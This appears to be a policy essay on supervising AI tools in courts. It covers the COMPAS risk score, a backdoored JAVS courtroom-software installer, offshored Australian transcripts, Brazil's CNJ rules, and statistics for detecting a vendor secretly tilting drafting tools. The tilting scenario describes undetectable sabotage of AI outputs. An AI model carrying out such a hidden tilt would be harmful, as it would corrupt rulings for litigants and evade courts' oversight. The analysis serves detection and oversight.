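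So a supervisor cannot simply demand a "fair" tool. Somebody has to choose which errors matter most, and in Broward County a private company in effect made that choice when it built the formula. The arithmetic also doesn't show that COMPAS was fair. Studies usually measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions, which depend on both who commits crimes and where the police look. If officers patrol black neighbourhoods more heavily, part of the difference in the first row comes from policing, and a tool that predicts arrests accurately will reproduce it.

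*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found an error in how ProPublica's reporters built their two-year dataset, which put the overall reoffending rate at 45.1% instead of 36.2%. The error barely changes the rates of wrong flags and missed reoffenders, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But it does change the share of flagged people who reoffend, the measure behind Northpointe's defence, so the true figures in the last row are probably lower for both groups.

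ProPublica also calculated that black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a higher score than white defendants of similar age, sex, criminal record and later conduct. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argue that this calculation mishandled age. Younger people score higher, and black defendants in the data tend to be younger. Once they subtracted their own estimate of the effect of age, the scores did not necessarily depend on race. They also found that a model using only age would be as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. Because their estimate is also a reconstruction, the question of race remains open years after ProPublica's analysis. Northpointe could probably have settled much of it by publishing the formula.

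### Defects that outsiders could only infer

According to Northpointe's documentation, the score is a weighted sum in which each year of age lowers the result by a fixed amount. If so, a graph of the lowest score at each age should be a straight line, because the people with the lowest scores are mostly those with no criminal history. Rudin and her colleagues found that the line bends. They estimate that the general score falls by 0.056 points a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 from then until 50, and by 0.021 after that.

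The cause may only be an imprecise description in a manual. But Rudin and colleagues stress that only the company can confirm what the formula is, and that such errors in documentation can go unnoticed for years. They also found many people with long criminal records and surprisingly low scores. Outsiders can't tell whether these scores come from typing mistakes, faults in the calculation, or a formula that is working correctly but gives past crimes little weight.

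Mistakes in the data are a more ordinary danger. Northpointe's COMPAS software uses 137 items from a questionnaire and official records, so there are many chances for error. Rudin and colleagues cite documented cases in which errors in people's criminal histories led to wrong COMPAS scores, which they had no way to correct once the decision was made. A public formula lets a defence lawyer recalculate the score, but it does not prevent every such error. In another scoring system, whose workings were public, wrong data contributed to the release of a man who committed a murder while on bail.

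The secrecy is harder to accept because the tools are not very accurate. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a tool rates a random person who reoffends as higher risk than a random person who does not, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. ProPublica put COMPAS at 63.6%, and Northpointe's own earlier study put it at 68%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a range of 64% to 73% for six pretrial tools, including the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine factors and whole-number weights. According to Rudin and colleagues, models based on age and the number of past crimes, simple enough for a judge to memorise, predict reoffending as well as complicated ones.

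The harm a bad score does depends on whether judges follow it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that risk scores have had at most modest effects on decisions about bail and sentences. In the first field trial that gave judges scores at random, which covered 1,891 cases, judges followed the Public Safety Assessment about 70% of the time, but their decisions were not measurably better or worse. Judges elsewhere often overrode the scores, and in Virginia the scores' influence seemed to fade over the years. These findings suggest that a vendor who secretly altered a risk formula would change fewer outcomes than one might fear. The same may not be true of newer tools that write summaries, because a judge can disregard a score and rely on the file, but may read only the summary.

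### A back door in the recording software

Justice AV Solutions (JAVS), an American company that sells courtroom recording equipment and software, cites more than 10,000 installations. In the spring of 2024, the company's own website was distributing a copy of Viewer, its program for opening the recordings, that contained a back door. Solak, Elkins and colleagues (2024), of the security company Rapid7, reported the compromise after tracing an infection at one of their customers.

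The customer had downloaded the installer from the official site on 5 March. The installer contained a file called fffmpeg.exe, one letter away from the legitimate ffmpeg.exe that the program normally uses. Once it ran, the file sent details of the computer to the attackers' server and waited for commands. Rapid7 also saw it launch scripts that tried to bypass Windows' malware scanning, switch off event logging and download another program. One of the programs on the attackers' server was meant to collect passwords saved in browsers, but it failed to run properly. Rapid7 told users to wipe every affected machine and reset all passwords, because removing the program would not necessarily end the attackers' access.

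The malware was slow to come to light, despite clear signs. The infected installer carried the digital signature of "Vanguard Tech Limited" instead of JAVS's own. On 2 April a Twitter user wrote that the JAVS download page was serving malware, but it is unclear whether anyone told the company. Rapid7 began investigating on 10 May, when its monitoring raised an alert, 66 days after its customer downloaded the installer. Three days later it found a second infected installer still on the official site.

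JAVS then withdrew every copy of that version, reset its passwords and audited its systems. It said the file had not come from JAVS and that nobody had compromised its source code or other releases. It also referred to "attempts to replace" its software, which understates what happened, because at least one customer had downloaded and run the false version. The advice to check the signature before installing was sound. A court technology office that had done so in March would have caught the problem that day.

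This was ordinary software, and Rapid7 found remote access and attempted password theft, not altered recordings. The attack is still the closest known example of the kind of intrusion described among the forms of misuse. JAVS Viewer runs on the court's own computers, so the attackers left a file there that a security company could examine. If they had instead broken into a hosted AI service and edited its instructions, there would have been no such file on the court's computers.

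### Australian hearings in Chennai

Private contractors have recorded and transcribed hearings in Australia's federal courts for decades. Until this year the contractor was VIQ Solutions, the Australian subsidiary of a Canadian company. In February 2026 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) revealed that VIQ had breached its contract by passing some of the work to e24 Technologies, a company in Chennai, India. The ABC also found that VIQ staff had raised the matter as early as August 2025 (Croft, 2026, *Sensitive Australian court files accessed by India-based firm*). Managers reportedly told them their concerns were "not relevant" and instructed them to stop spreading "rumours".

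A week after the broadcast, VIQ confirmed that there had been data privacy incidents. The courts then tried to find out what had left the country but could not. Officials told a Senate hearing that VIQ's Canadian parent had repeatedly refused to show them an outside security company's investigation report (iTnews, *Australian cyber teams test data security controls after Court transcriptions offshored*). VIQ was also allegedly withholding a second report, which it had commissioned in Australia. The Federal Court hired another company, CyberCX, to examine the information it did have.

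Sia Lagos, the Federal Court's chief executive, told senators that the court had put measures in place to know that recordings stayed in Australia and that people could open them only from there. The courts' specialists still believed that the data had remained on servers in Sydney. Even if it had, somebody in Chennai could read or play a file held in Sydney, and senators pointed out that nothing ruled out screenshots or other copies. The courts had checked how the vendor's system was designed, but this did not tell them who was doing the work.

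The family court thought that 136 of its files might be affected. The Federal Court, using information that was already months old, put its number at 10. Neither had told the people in those cases. David Pringle, the family court's chief executive, said that the courts lacked the information to decide whether they had to, and that alerting people unnecessarily could distress them. His argument would be more persuasive if nobody knew which of thousands of files had leaked. With only 146 files in question, the courts could have written to everyone concerned, and someone whose address appears in a family dispute might have wanted to take precautions. The vendor's refusal to share its reports left both the courts and the litigants uninformed.

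VIQ's Australian operations entered voluntary administration, a form of insolvency, in March. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice to the Profession* (2026) records that the administrators told the court on 3 June that the business was winding down, and that the court negotiated service until 30 June. The court had already planned for this. Under the replacement arrangements in its *Access to Transcript*, court staff now check each transcript order and pass it to one of five companies. A court that depended on a single vendor for drafting tools, with its data and working habits built around them, would probably find it much harder to switch in 27 days.

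*Court transcript collapse exposes outsourcing risks* (Neilson, 2026) reports that people had complained before the breach about inaccurate and late transcripts and about prices of $3,000 to $5,000 for one day of hearings.

The proven wrong, that VIQ Solutions used a subcontractor it was not allowed to use, does not involve AI. VIQ also kept a problem from the courts it served, a danger that remains hypothetical for language-model tools. VIQ markets AI transcription and had announced a multi-year deal to supply its NetScribe tool to the subcontractor, e24. But the deal covered e24's work for transcription companies across India, and there is no evidence that the tool processed the Australian court files.

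### Whether anyone has tilted a case on purpose

No public evidence shows that an AI vendor has deliberately tilted the outcome of a court case, and none of the cases above shows anyone trying to. Northpointe was protecting a product, the JAVS intruders seem to have wanted access and passwords, and VIQ presumably wanted cheaper labour. The dispute over the email of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor comes closest to deliberate interference. But email is ordinary software rather than AI, and Microsoft's denial that it stopped serving the court could be true even if somebody closed one person's account. The incident disrupted the prosecutor's work but did not change a ruling.

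How reassuring this is depends on how likely a secret tilt is to be discovered. Suppose five vendors had each secretly tilted a court tool. If each had an independent 50% chance of exposure, the chance that all five would remain undiscovered would be only 3% (0.5 to the fifth power). If each had a 10% chance, it would be 59%. A clean public record would therefore be strong evidence of honest vendors in the first case but weak evidence in the second.

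The real chance is probably nearer the lower figure. As far as is publicly known, no court's routine checks uncovered any of these faults. Reporters tested COMPAS because Florida's law gave them the scores. A security company found the JAVS file because it was monitoring a customer's computers, and the Australian breach came out because employees talked. Even then, about six months passed between the first known complaint about the transcripts and the broadcast. A vendor that slanted its drafts would leave no strange file or foreign subcontractor to discover, and perhaps only two or three employees would know.

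It also matters whether a court has a correct result to compare with the software's output. A later arrest provides a rough test of a risk score, but as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, the correctness of a legal opinion is intrinsically hard to measure. Ordinary software that assigns cases to judges by lot could be rigged to influence a case through the choice of judge, but this is easier to detect because a fair lottery has known odds. In a court with ten judges, a litigant with 20 cases should meet any one judge about twice. The chance that a fair draw would send eight or more of those cases to one particular judge is about 1 in 2,400. Among thousands of such litigants, a few of these runs would occur by luck, so a suspicious pattern justifies an inquiry but does not prove fraud. Anyone with the list of assignments can do this calculation, but no check this simple exists for a draft ruling.

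There are better reasons than the lack of a known case to think that vendors rarely tilt their tools deliberately. Courts have used language-model tools only briefly and often in small trials, so vendors have had little opportunity, and tilting also carries a commercial risk for them. Those reasons will weaken if the tools spread to criminal and family cases and the sums at stake grow. The lack of a known case is therefore a poor argument against supervision and an equally poor basis for claiming that vendors are already cheating.

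## The case for one supervising body, and the case against it

A court with no outside supervisor still has some protection against bad software. The judge reads the tool's output, the parties can object to the result, a higher court can overturn it, and an office at the court decides which tools to allow. If these checks caught most faults, a supervising body for the whole jurisdiction would add expense and a new source of pressure on judges for little gain. The checks catch obvious errors in single cases fairly well, but they are much worse at catching a fault that shifts many rulings slightly, which is what a biased tool or a faulty update made without notice would probably produce.

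### The judge as the safeguard

Many rules on court AI rely on the judge to catch its mistakes, which is risky. In the experiments behind Green's criticism of such rules, people discounted good advice and accepted bad advice, and their overrides tended to make decisions worse. Training weakens the habit of deferring to a machine but does not end it. Explanations can strengthen the habit, since people may trust a recommendation more when it comes with reasons, even if it is wrong. It is also odd for an agency to buy an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes.

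A Detroit case fits Green's second complaint, that a human reviewer makes a poor tool acceptable and then takes the blame for its errors. After face-recognition software led police to arrest the wrong man, the software companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this second complaint. Its 7,651 participants rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. They thought an algorithm less fair than a human judge, but the difference disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if the human barely scrutinised it. The effect was complete among white and conservative participants but only partial in other groups. The public may therefore accept a reviewed decision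 even if the review is poor. The experiments measured opinions of fairness, not how many errors reviewers catch.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi disagree with Green on that question. They find no sign that judges treat risk scores as a shortcut. In one laboratory study, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The field trial of the Public Safety Assessment also supports them, but it deserves less weight than its size suggests because a single judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, made the bail decisions (Harvard Gazette, 2024). Another study in their review looked at 62 judges and found that a minority did better than the algorithm when they departed from it. Those judges were less likely to release defendants who faced violent charges, while the weaker ones jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicts little.

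The two sides are closer than they seem, because a judge who ignores the software and a judge who obeys it both fail to separate its good advice from its bad. Experts outside the courts have the same trouble. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score attached. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the objective mark if the score was labeled as coming from AI rather than from a human.

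Judges also respond to who will be blamed for a mistake. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail decisions made with and without an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%, apparently because judges had less to fear from a mistake when they could point to a recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that judges who face partisan elections became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon after. An official seal on a drafting tool might protect judges from blame in the same way, which would be a drawback of central approval.

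The research so far is mostly about scores. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) looks at more everyday paperwork, in Los Angeles debt cases where the defendant never answered and the company that had bought the debt asked to win by default. The court's research attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. In an audit of 188 such judgments, 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% should have been for a smaller sum, and 32% needed corrections before judgment. The court had rejected none of 92 randomly chosen requests, though six had defects of the most serious kind.

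The team then worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build an assistant based on a language model. It gives a recommendation on each requirement and links to the supporting passage in the file. Of 66 law students who reviewed cases, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. They caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had got right.

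This is the best evidence here for human review, but the conditions were favourable. The questions were factual, each verdict came with a quotation to check, and the students had up to ten minutes per case. Someone reviewing a draft ruling on a contested motion has no such checklist, and no link would reveal a precedent that the tool missed. The audit also shows that courts perform poorly without AI, so a supervisor who compared AI only with a perfect judge would block tools that help.

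### Objections and appeals

Courts normally depend on the parties to point out mistakes, but in Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases. The court sends up to 30,000 requests for default judgment a year to its staff for review, and Worledge and colleagues estimate that more than a thousand of the resulting judgments may be wrong each year. If staff used a faulty AI summary in one of these cases, the defendant would not be there to point out the error.

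Appeals do catch some of what judges miss. In June 2025, in *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out an order that relied on cases that do not exist. In that order, the trial judge had refused to reopen a divorce for a wife who said she had not been properly notified. An AI system used by the court was probably not at fault, since The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) notes that a lawyer apparently drafted the order, a common practice in state courts. Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a trial court relied on a prosecutor's brief that cited invented cases when it refused a new trial to Hannah Payne, a convicted murderer. The state's Supreme Court vacated the refusal.

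In both cases a judge relied on someone else's text without noticing that it cited made-up rulings, and the higher court corrected the result because anyone can check whether a cited ruling exists. A tool that led judges to grant 53% of some kind of motion instead of 50% would leave no such error to find. Each decision would be defensible on its own, and higher courts usually defer to the trial judge on close questions.

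### What New York's approval means

That leaves the office that approves the software. Williams read the ten sources of binding rules and guidance on AI tools that apply in New York to assess how well they equip people to judge those tools. The sources include the court system's interim AI policy, its 2026 rule on AI in filings, a national ethics opinion, several bar association reports and material from lawyers' training courses. To follow these rules sensibly, a person would need to know how often a tool fails at a given task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reader is to notice them.

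Training courses teach lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate, a playbook for legal-aid groups advises them to establish their own, and NCSC experts recommend independent testing. The policy for judges and court staff declares general-purpose AI unsuitable for legal writing and research, which in effect puts it on a do-not-use list for that work, but nobody has measured which specialist tools belong on such a list. The state bar's committee concedes that figures on risks and benefits are generally unavailable.

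According to Williams, institutions fill the gap with training, checklists, sign-offs and small pilots whose results nobody shares. A law firm in a Mississippi case had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of its lawyers still filed invented citations. Even the published studies provide little evidence together, because each tests a few products at one point in time and the tasks differ between studies.

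Only two of the ten items deal mainly with judges and court staff, so much of the study concerns lawyers. But the court system has the same gap. The advisory committee behind the interim policy has more than 40 members, including judges, administrators, lawyers, academics and others with regular jobs elsewhere. Williams thinks this structure suits issuing guidance but not producing evidence.

The technology office's approval covers a product's safety, not its fitness for a task. For example, according to the committee's report, the New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), the original list of approved tools included ChatGPT, although the interim policy rules out general-purpose programs for legal research. The technology office also tried Microsoft's Copilot Chat for two months with more than 200 judges and employees.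 The committee reported that the great majority of the feedback was positive, but the feedback doesn't measure how often the program misled them. An office can check once, for everyone, whether a product keeps confidential data private. Suitability, however, changes with the task, the type of document and the version of the model, and testing it requires someone who already has the right answers.

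Williams studied the rules in one state and did not observe how judges work, so some chambers may know more about their tools than the documents show, though any such knowledge is not shared outside those chambers.

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then win public approval before adopting it. He puts this duty on the agency that wants the tool and does not call for a single body to supervise all agencies. A small court, however, may be unable to produce this evidence.

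### Why one judge cannot see a small tilt

Suppose judges grant 50% of a certain kind of motion, and after a change to their drafting tool they grant 53%. Over 15,000 rulings, that is about 450 cases with a different result. To detect it, someone has to compare a group of rulings from before the change with a group from after it, and both groups must be large enough that luck would rarely produce such a gap. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance, called the power of the test, of detecting a real shift. The number of rulings in each group is then roughly

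*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 1.96 reflects the 5% and 0.84 the 80%. With rates of 0.50 and 0.53 this gives 7.84 × 0.4991 / 0.0009, or about 4,350.

A judge with 300 assisted rulings a year would need fourteen and a half years to fill one group, while fifty such judges together would need three and a half months. If the court has kept its earlier rulings, they can serve as the "before" group. Otherwise, the court must collect both groups, which takes twice as long. A single judge could not finish in practice, because the vendor would have replaced the model many times by then.

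The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The cases in the two groups are comparable. A new statute, or more defendants with lawyers, could move the rate by three points with no change in the software.
- Every court records the same outcome in the same way, as a yes or a no.
- All the "after" rulings come from one version of the tool.
- Someone runs the test once. A supervisor who tested forty sound tools would expect two false alarms.
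- Each ruling counts as an independent draw.

The last assumption is reasonable when the same judges supply the rulings in both groups, because their habits largely cancel out. It fails if one set of judges has the tool and another does not. If judges' grant rates vary with a standard deviation of seven points, detecting a three-point difference would take roughly 100 judges in each set, even with 300 rulings from each judge. Judges also differ in how closely they follow risk recommendations, and the American Constitution Society (2018) reports tremendous variation in this among judges in Kentucky and Virginia.

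Large comparisons of this kind are possible. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with Pakistan's judiciary to randomly assign 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant built for those courts, and training on how to use it. The second received the tool and only a general course on technology and law, and the third took only the general course. In a district with the median share of judges in the first group, courts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%, and appeals fell slightly. The researchers note that experiments are rarely large enough to detect effects on a court's output. No single court could have run an experiment of this size. Trial results may still not carry over to ordinary use, because judges' response to advice can depend on the trial's design, a problem that *Evaluating Prediction-based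 Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) formalizes.

Williams doubts that statistics apply to generated text at all, since each document is a particular piece of writing and an assessment of one does not extend to the next. That is a fair point about whether a given draft is sound. Counting outcomes has the narrower purpose of showing that rulings shifted when the software changed. It cannot show whether 50% or 53% was the right rate, so a person still has to read cases to find out what happened.

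Pooling is also not always necessary. The tilt against tenants in the housing example would show up in a couple of hundred summaries, which one busy court could collect. At the other extreme, detecting a one-point shift in outcomes would take some 39,000 rulings in each group, or over two and a half years' work for the fifty judges. Pooling helps most with tilts between those sizes, which are too small for one court to detect but large enough to change hundreds of results.

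### Expertise, bargaining and equal treatment

Testing takes skilled work, most of which can be reused. For the Los Angeles debt study, law students labelled 188 cases, three students to a case, each spending about 14 minutes. That comes to more than 130 hours for one narrow task, not counting the time lawyers and judges spent writing and revising the instructions. The requirements come from California's Civil Code, so every county in the state could use the same answer key. Riverside has a $10,000 trial agreement for Learned Hand and would find it hard to justify spending more than that on testing it.

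Courts that share reports also find rare faults sooner. If a tool ruins one draft in 2,000, a judge with 300 drafts a year will see the fault about once in seven years and probably blame it on a bad file. Fifty judges together will see it seven or eight times a year, and if they all report it to one body, someone there may notice that the reports are alike.

Popotas (2026), in *AI and Judicial Independence*, takes unification furthest. He wants institutions to have exclusive control over AI in courtrooms, to buy and test it centrally, and to use their bargaining power to secure ownership of court data, a right to audit, and vendors' liability for defects that cause miscarriages of justice. A vendor loses little business by refusing one small county, but would lose much more by refusing a state. The state's advantage shrinks if it then moves all its courts onto a single product, because every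 court would find it harder to leave that vendor.

His main concern is equality. If one judge has a good research tool and another has none, identical cases may end differently, and rich courts will tend to have better tools. This is true, but litigants already face large differences between judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme variation even though judges received their cases at random. A common tool might narrow these gaps, but if it were slanted, its uniform results would still look like equal treatment.

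### Pressure on judges

The most serious objection to a single body is that it could be used to control judges. Popotas himself lists some ways this could happen, such as tying pay to performance or giving the executive control over training data. He is inconsistent about the danger, because he includes ministries of justice among the institutions that should take exclusive control but later writes that neither the executive nor private vendors should control judges' tools.

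In *Rowicz*, a Polish dispute of this kind, a Warsaw court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a case-allocation system under the executive's control is compatible with judicial independence. In March 2026 the advocate general advising the Court of Justice concluded that EU law permits automated random allocation if safeguards prevent arbitrary use and interference, but forbids rules that let someone take a case from a judge without set criteria or stated reasons.

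Pooling records makes this worry more serious, because a record of how every judge rules can also be used to rank judges. Prompts are even more sensitive, because a supervisor who read them would see half-formed thoughts about undecided cases. Williams mentions in a footnote that New York's court system retains the prompts of judges and staff as records subject to audit and disclosure.

The body can avoid much of this when it collects statistics. To test for a shift, it needs only the number of motions decided and the number granted, from each court for each version of a tool, with no judge's name attached. But once a count looks suspicious, someone has to read the drafts. That person should have no say in judges' promotion, discipline or assignments, and should be hard to dismiss. Members of New York's advisory committee serve two-year terms at the pleasure of the Chief Administrative Judge,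 which is adequate for giving advice but too weak a protection for a body that can stop a tool or read drafts.

Judges also face pressure without a single supervising body, because they depend on vendor choices they cannot see, and the vendor has no duty to respect their independence.

### Unlike courts, and one office to fool

A rule that suits a large city court may be useless in a rural one. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges overwhelmingly ignored Pennsylvania's statewide risk tool for sentencing, and that even firm supporters of risk assessment disliked it. The study attributes the failure to differences in how counties used pre-sentence reports, changes the sentencing commission made after years of resistance, and problems in how the information reached judges. Central bodies also seem to prefer uniform rules. New York's committee advised against a separate rule on lawyers'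 use of AI in the state's commercial courts, mainly because it wanted one rule for the whole system.

Pennsylvania's mistake was to prescribe a tool. A supervising body can instead set the tests and hold the power to stop a system, while each court chooses what to use and for which tasks. The tests still have to differ, because an answer key for California debt cases is no use for bail decisions. A body that certified "legal research" in general would repeat New York's problem on a larger scale.

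Centralisation also creates a single point of failure. If one office approves a defective tool, every court gets the defect. An archive of drafts from every court would be a bigger target for theft than any county's server, though courts can keep the drafts locally and send only counts. A vendor that wants favourable treatment would also have only one office to win over, and it could do so without bribery. New York's committee saw demonstrations from developers and users of AI tools, and it called NCSC's material on AI especially valuable, including that of a consortium formed with the Thomson Reuters Institute. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that Thomson Reuters sells two of the three AI tools federal judges use most, Westlaw's AI research service and CoCounsel. There is no evidence that this influenced the committee, and court bodies have few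 other sources of expertise.

Separate courts are easier for vendors to win over, one at a time, than a single supervising body, and outsiders are less likely to notice. The body's approval also need not oblige anyone to use a product. In New York a judge or supervisor may forbid an approved product for a particular task, which limits the damage when the supervising office approves a bad tool but doesn't help when it wrongly rejects a good one.

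### The price of waiting

New York created its committee in April 2024, and its interim policy took effect eighteen months later, in October 2025. The committee knew that judges and staff were using AI in the meantime. Popotas accepts that a secure official system needs considerable investment from courts short of money, and expects some judges to prefer their own tools even when an official one exists. A slow supervisor could therefore push judges towards private accounts, where supervision is weakest.

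Waiting also hurts litigants. If the Pakistani estimate held elsewhere, a two-year delay would mean around 3,700 fewer resolved cases in a typical district. In Los Angeles, perhaps two thousand more people would have wrong debt judgments against them, and a tested assistant might have caught some of those errors.

Mehmood and colleagues' experiment also suggests an answer, because it studied the tool while courts were using it. A supervising body could admit a low-risk tool quickly and introduce it in randomly chosen courts first, so that the courts still waiting serve as the comparison group. The trial also gives a reason for central effort, since judges who received targeted training used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those who had only the general course. It is less reassuring about quality, because the researchers relied partly on appeal rates, and the Los Angeles figures show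 that many wrong judgments go uncontested.

### Whether cooperation would be enough

A sceptic could accept the arithmetic and still reject the new body, because pooling takes agreement on what to count, and fifty courts could agree on that without giving anyone power over them. Williams asks for shared benchmarks and test software built with computer scientists, not for a regulator. Software that picks out relevant documents for lawyers before a trial is the only kind of legal AI with solid evidence behind it. Researchers and lawyers produced that evidence together, and courts have accepted it for over a decade.

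Cooperation works less well when a vendor or court has something to lose. VIQ's Canadian parent refused to show its investigation report even to Australia's federal courts, and a voluntary group of county courts would probably be refused too. Nor could such a group make a member report an embarrassing failure or switch off a tool its judges depended on. The argument for giving one body legal powers rests mainly on cases like these, which may be rare, and on the fact that a voluntary pool would lack figures from the least cooperative vendors and courts.

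## Central supervision inside the judiciary: Brazil and India

Brazil and India both want judges to supervise court AI with legal powers that a voluntary group of courts would lack. Brazil's national committee first met in September 2025, and India's Supreme Court published draft regulations for a permanent, full-time body in June 2026. Keeping supervision inside the judiciary makes it harder for a ministry to use that supervision against judges, but it leaves courts to supervise other courts, and often themselves.

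### Who sits on Brazil's committee

The National Council of Justice (CNJ) oversees the administration of Brazil's courts and can discipline judges. Its *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) sets rules for court AI, which took effect in July 2025 for all the courts it oversees. The resolution replaced 2020 rules that were not written with generative tools in mind, and it created a national committee to help the council apply and supervise the new ones.

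The original text gave the committee 14 full members. Ten can vote: two council members, seven judges and a council employee. The other four represent the bar association, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society, and may speak but not vote. CNJ's *Resolução nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026) amended the article on membership, but the committee's internal rules, issued a month later in CNJ's *Portaria Presidência nº 166 de 23 de abril de 2026* (2026), kept this division.

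CNJ's *Portaria Presidência nº 270 de 27 de agosto de 2025* (2025), the ordinance that named the first members, gave the civil-society seat to the technology secretary of the Supreme Federal Tribunal, with a law professor as her alternate. The secretary was not an outsider to the courts, though she may well have been the best-qualified person available. The members serve unpaid alongside their regular jobs and meet mostly by video. The ordinance assigned them a two-person secretariat made up of a judge and a council employee.

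### An eviction tool in a Brazilian court

A state court in Brazil does not need outside approval to buy a hosted tool that uses a commercial language model to summarise eviction files and draft the rulings. The court assesses the risk itself, using a national list that sorts purposes into low and high risk.

Summarising documents is low-risk if a person supervises it. Producing text to support a ruling is also low-risk if the judge settles the final version and the tool follows the judge's instructions, especially on the merits. Using a tool to reach conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts is high-risk. The same drafting software can therefore fall into either category. A judge who tells it that the tenant wins, and why, is using it for a low-risk purpose, while one who uploads the file and asks for a ruling is probably using it for a high-risk one. The court's entry in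 the register would be the same in both cases.

The list also counts a task as low-risk if it only prepares for a high-risk one. A summary of the evidence seems to qualify, so a tool that gave tenants less space in its summaries would get the lightest checks. Barboza and Buss (2026) similarly argue in *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?* ("Who decides what the judge sees?") that decisive stages of judging still fall outside the resolution's controls.

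A system classed as high-risk needs regular audits and an impact assessment, which is a written evaluation of its purpose, data, risks and safeguards. The court must keep the assessment up to date and publish its conclusions. More importantly, courts may not use private or external language models for high-risk purposes. The court that wants the eviction tool also chooses its risk class, and if it chose high-risk, it would have to give up the tool or rebuild it on a model of its own.

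Next, the court enters the tool in Sinapses, a platform on which the council stores, tests and shares the courts' AI models and keeps the national register of AI systems in use. The court must register a low-risk tool before launch, but needs to state little more than the tool's purpose and whether it was bought or built. If the vendor's licence forbids depositing the code, the court must instead list the language models and other components with their versions and suppliers. Its electronic case system must also display the models in use and their versions. If the vendor updated a model without telling the court, the system would still show the old version.

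Judges may choose whether to mention generative AI in a ruling, but the court's system must log its use automatically. Some courts require more. *Uso de IA na justiça do Amazonas precisará ser declarado* (Júnior, 2026) reports that the state court of Amazonas decided in July 2026 to make judges and staff declare AI use that influences a decision, with penalties ranging from a notice to disciplinary proceedings. Text correction, translation and summaries for organising work are exempt, so the eviction summary might go undeclared even there.

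If a court offers none made for the judiciary, its judges may subscribe to an AI tool privately. They have to take training, report the use to their court and keep sealed material out of the tool unless they anonymise or otherwise protect it.

The resolution bans some systems whatever the court's assessment, including those whose results people cannot review or change and those that recognise emotions from biometric data. It bans ranking people by behaviour, social situation or personality to judge whether their claims or testimony are plausible. It also bans rulings from using predictions of crime or reoffending based on personal traits or behaviour in their reasoning, so a Brazilian judge could not cite a COMPAS score as the judge in the Loomis case did. The ban does not list predictions that a defendant will miss a hearing. A tool that made them would probably count as profiling, which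 is high-risk but legal.

### What the committee can make a court do

The committee can overrule a court's choice of risk class, on its own initiative or after a reasoned request, and it can order an impact assessment. It can forbid or limit commercial tools that judges use under private licences, for example if the terms of service put court data at risk. Courts need its permission before they use high-risk facial recognition. It also writes the rules for Sinapses and the audit protocol.

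The committee's most important power over the eviction tool is to raise its risk class, which would amount to a ban as long as the tool ran on a commercial model. The internal rules make this difficult. Raising a tool's risk class takes an absolute majority of the voting members, or six of ten under the original membership. Lowering it takes only a majority of those present, so four votes can be enough. The member who prepares the case has up to 60 days, and any voting member can then delay the decision for up to 30 more. A contested reclassification could easily take three months, during which the tool would normally stay in use. In an urgent case the president can act alone and seek the committee's approval afterwards. The full council can reverse any committee decision.

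There are decent reasons for this caution. The resolution includes a commitment to respect the courts' autonomy, and judges would worry if a small committee could shut down a state court's software on a narrow vote. The groups without a vote also have some protection, because the bar, the prosecutors and other entitled bodies can petition the committee if they see signs that a tool violates fundamental rights. The president may not dismiss a petition from the bar, prosecutors or public defenders without putting it to the members.

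The committee monitors breaches but has no disciplinary role and can only refer them to the responsible body. A supervisor of judges' tools needs that separation, but here it is weak. The 2025 ordinance gave an alternate's seat to a judge from the council's inspectorate, which handles complaints against judges. At the committee's first meeting, Rodrigo Badaró, a lawyer and council member, proposed bringing the inspectorate and the ombudsman into the committee's structure to create a channel for reports and filter out unfounded complaints (CNJ, *Ata n. 2349177*, minutes of 30 September 2025). Those aims are sensible, but judges may choose not to report an AI error if they think the report might reach the inspectorate.

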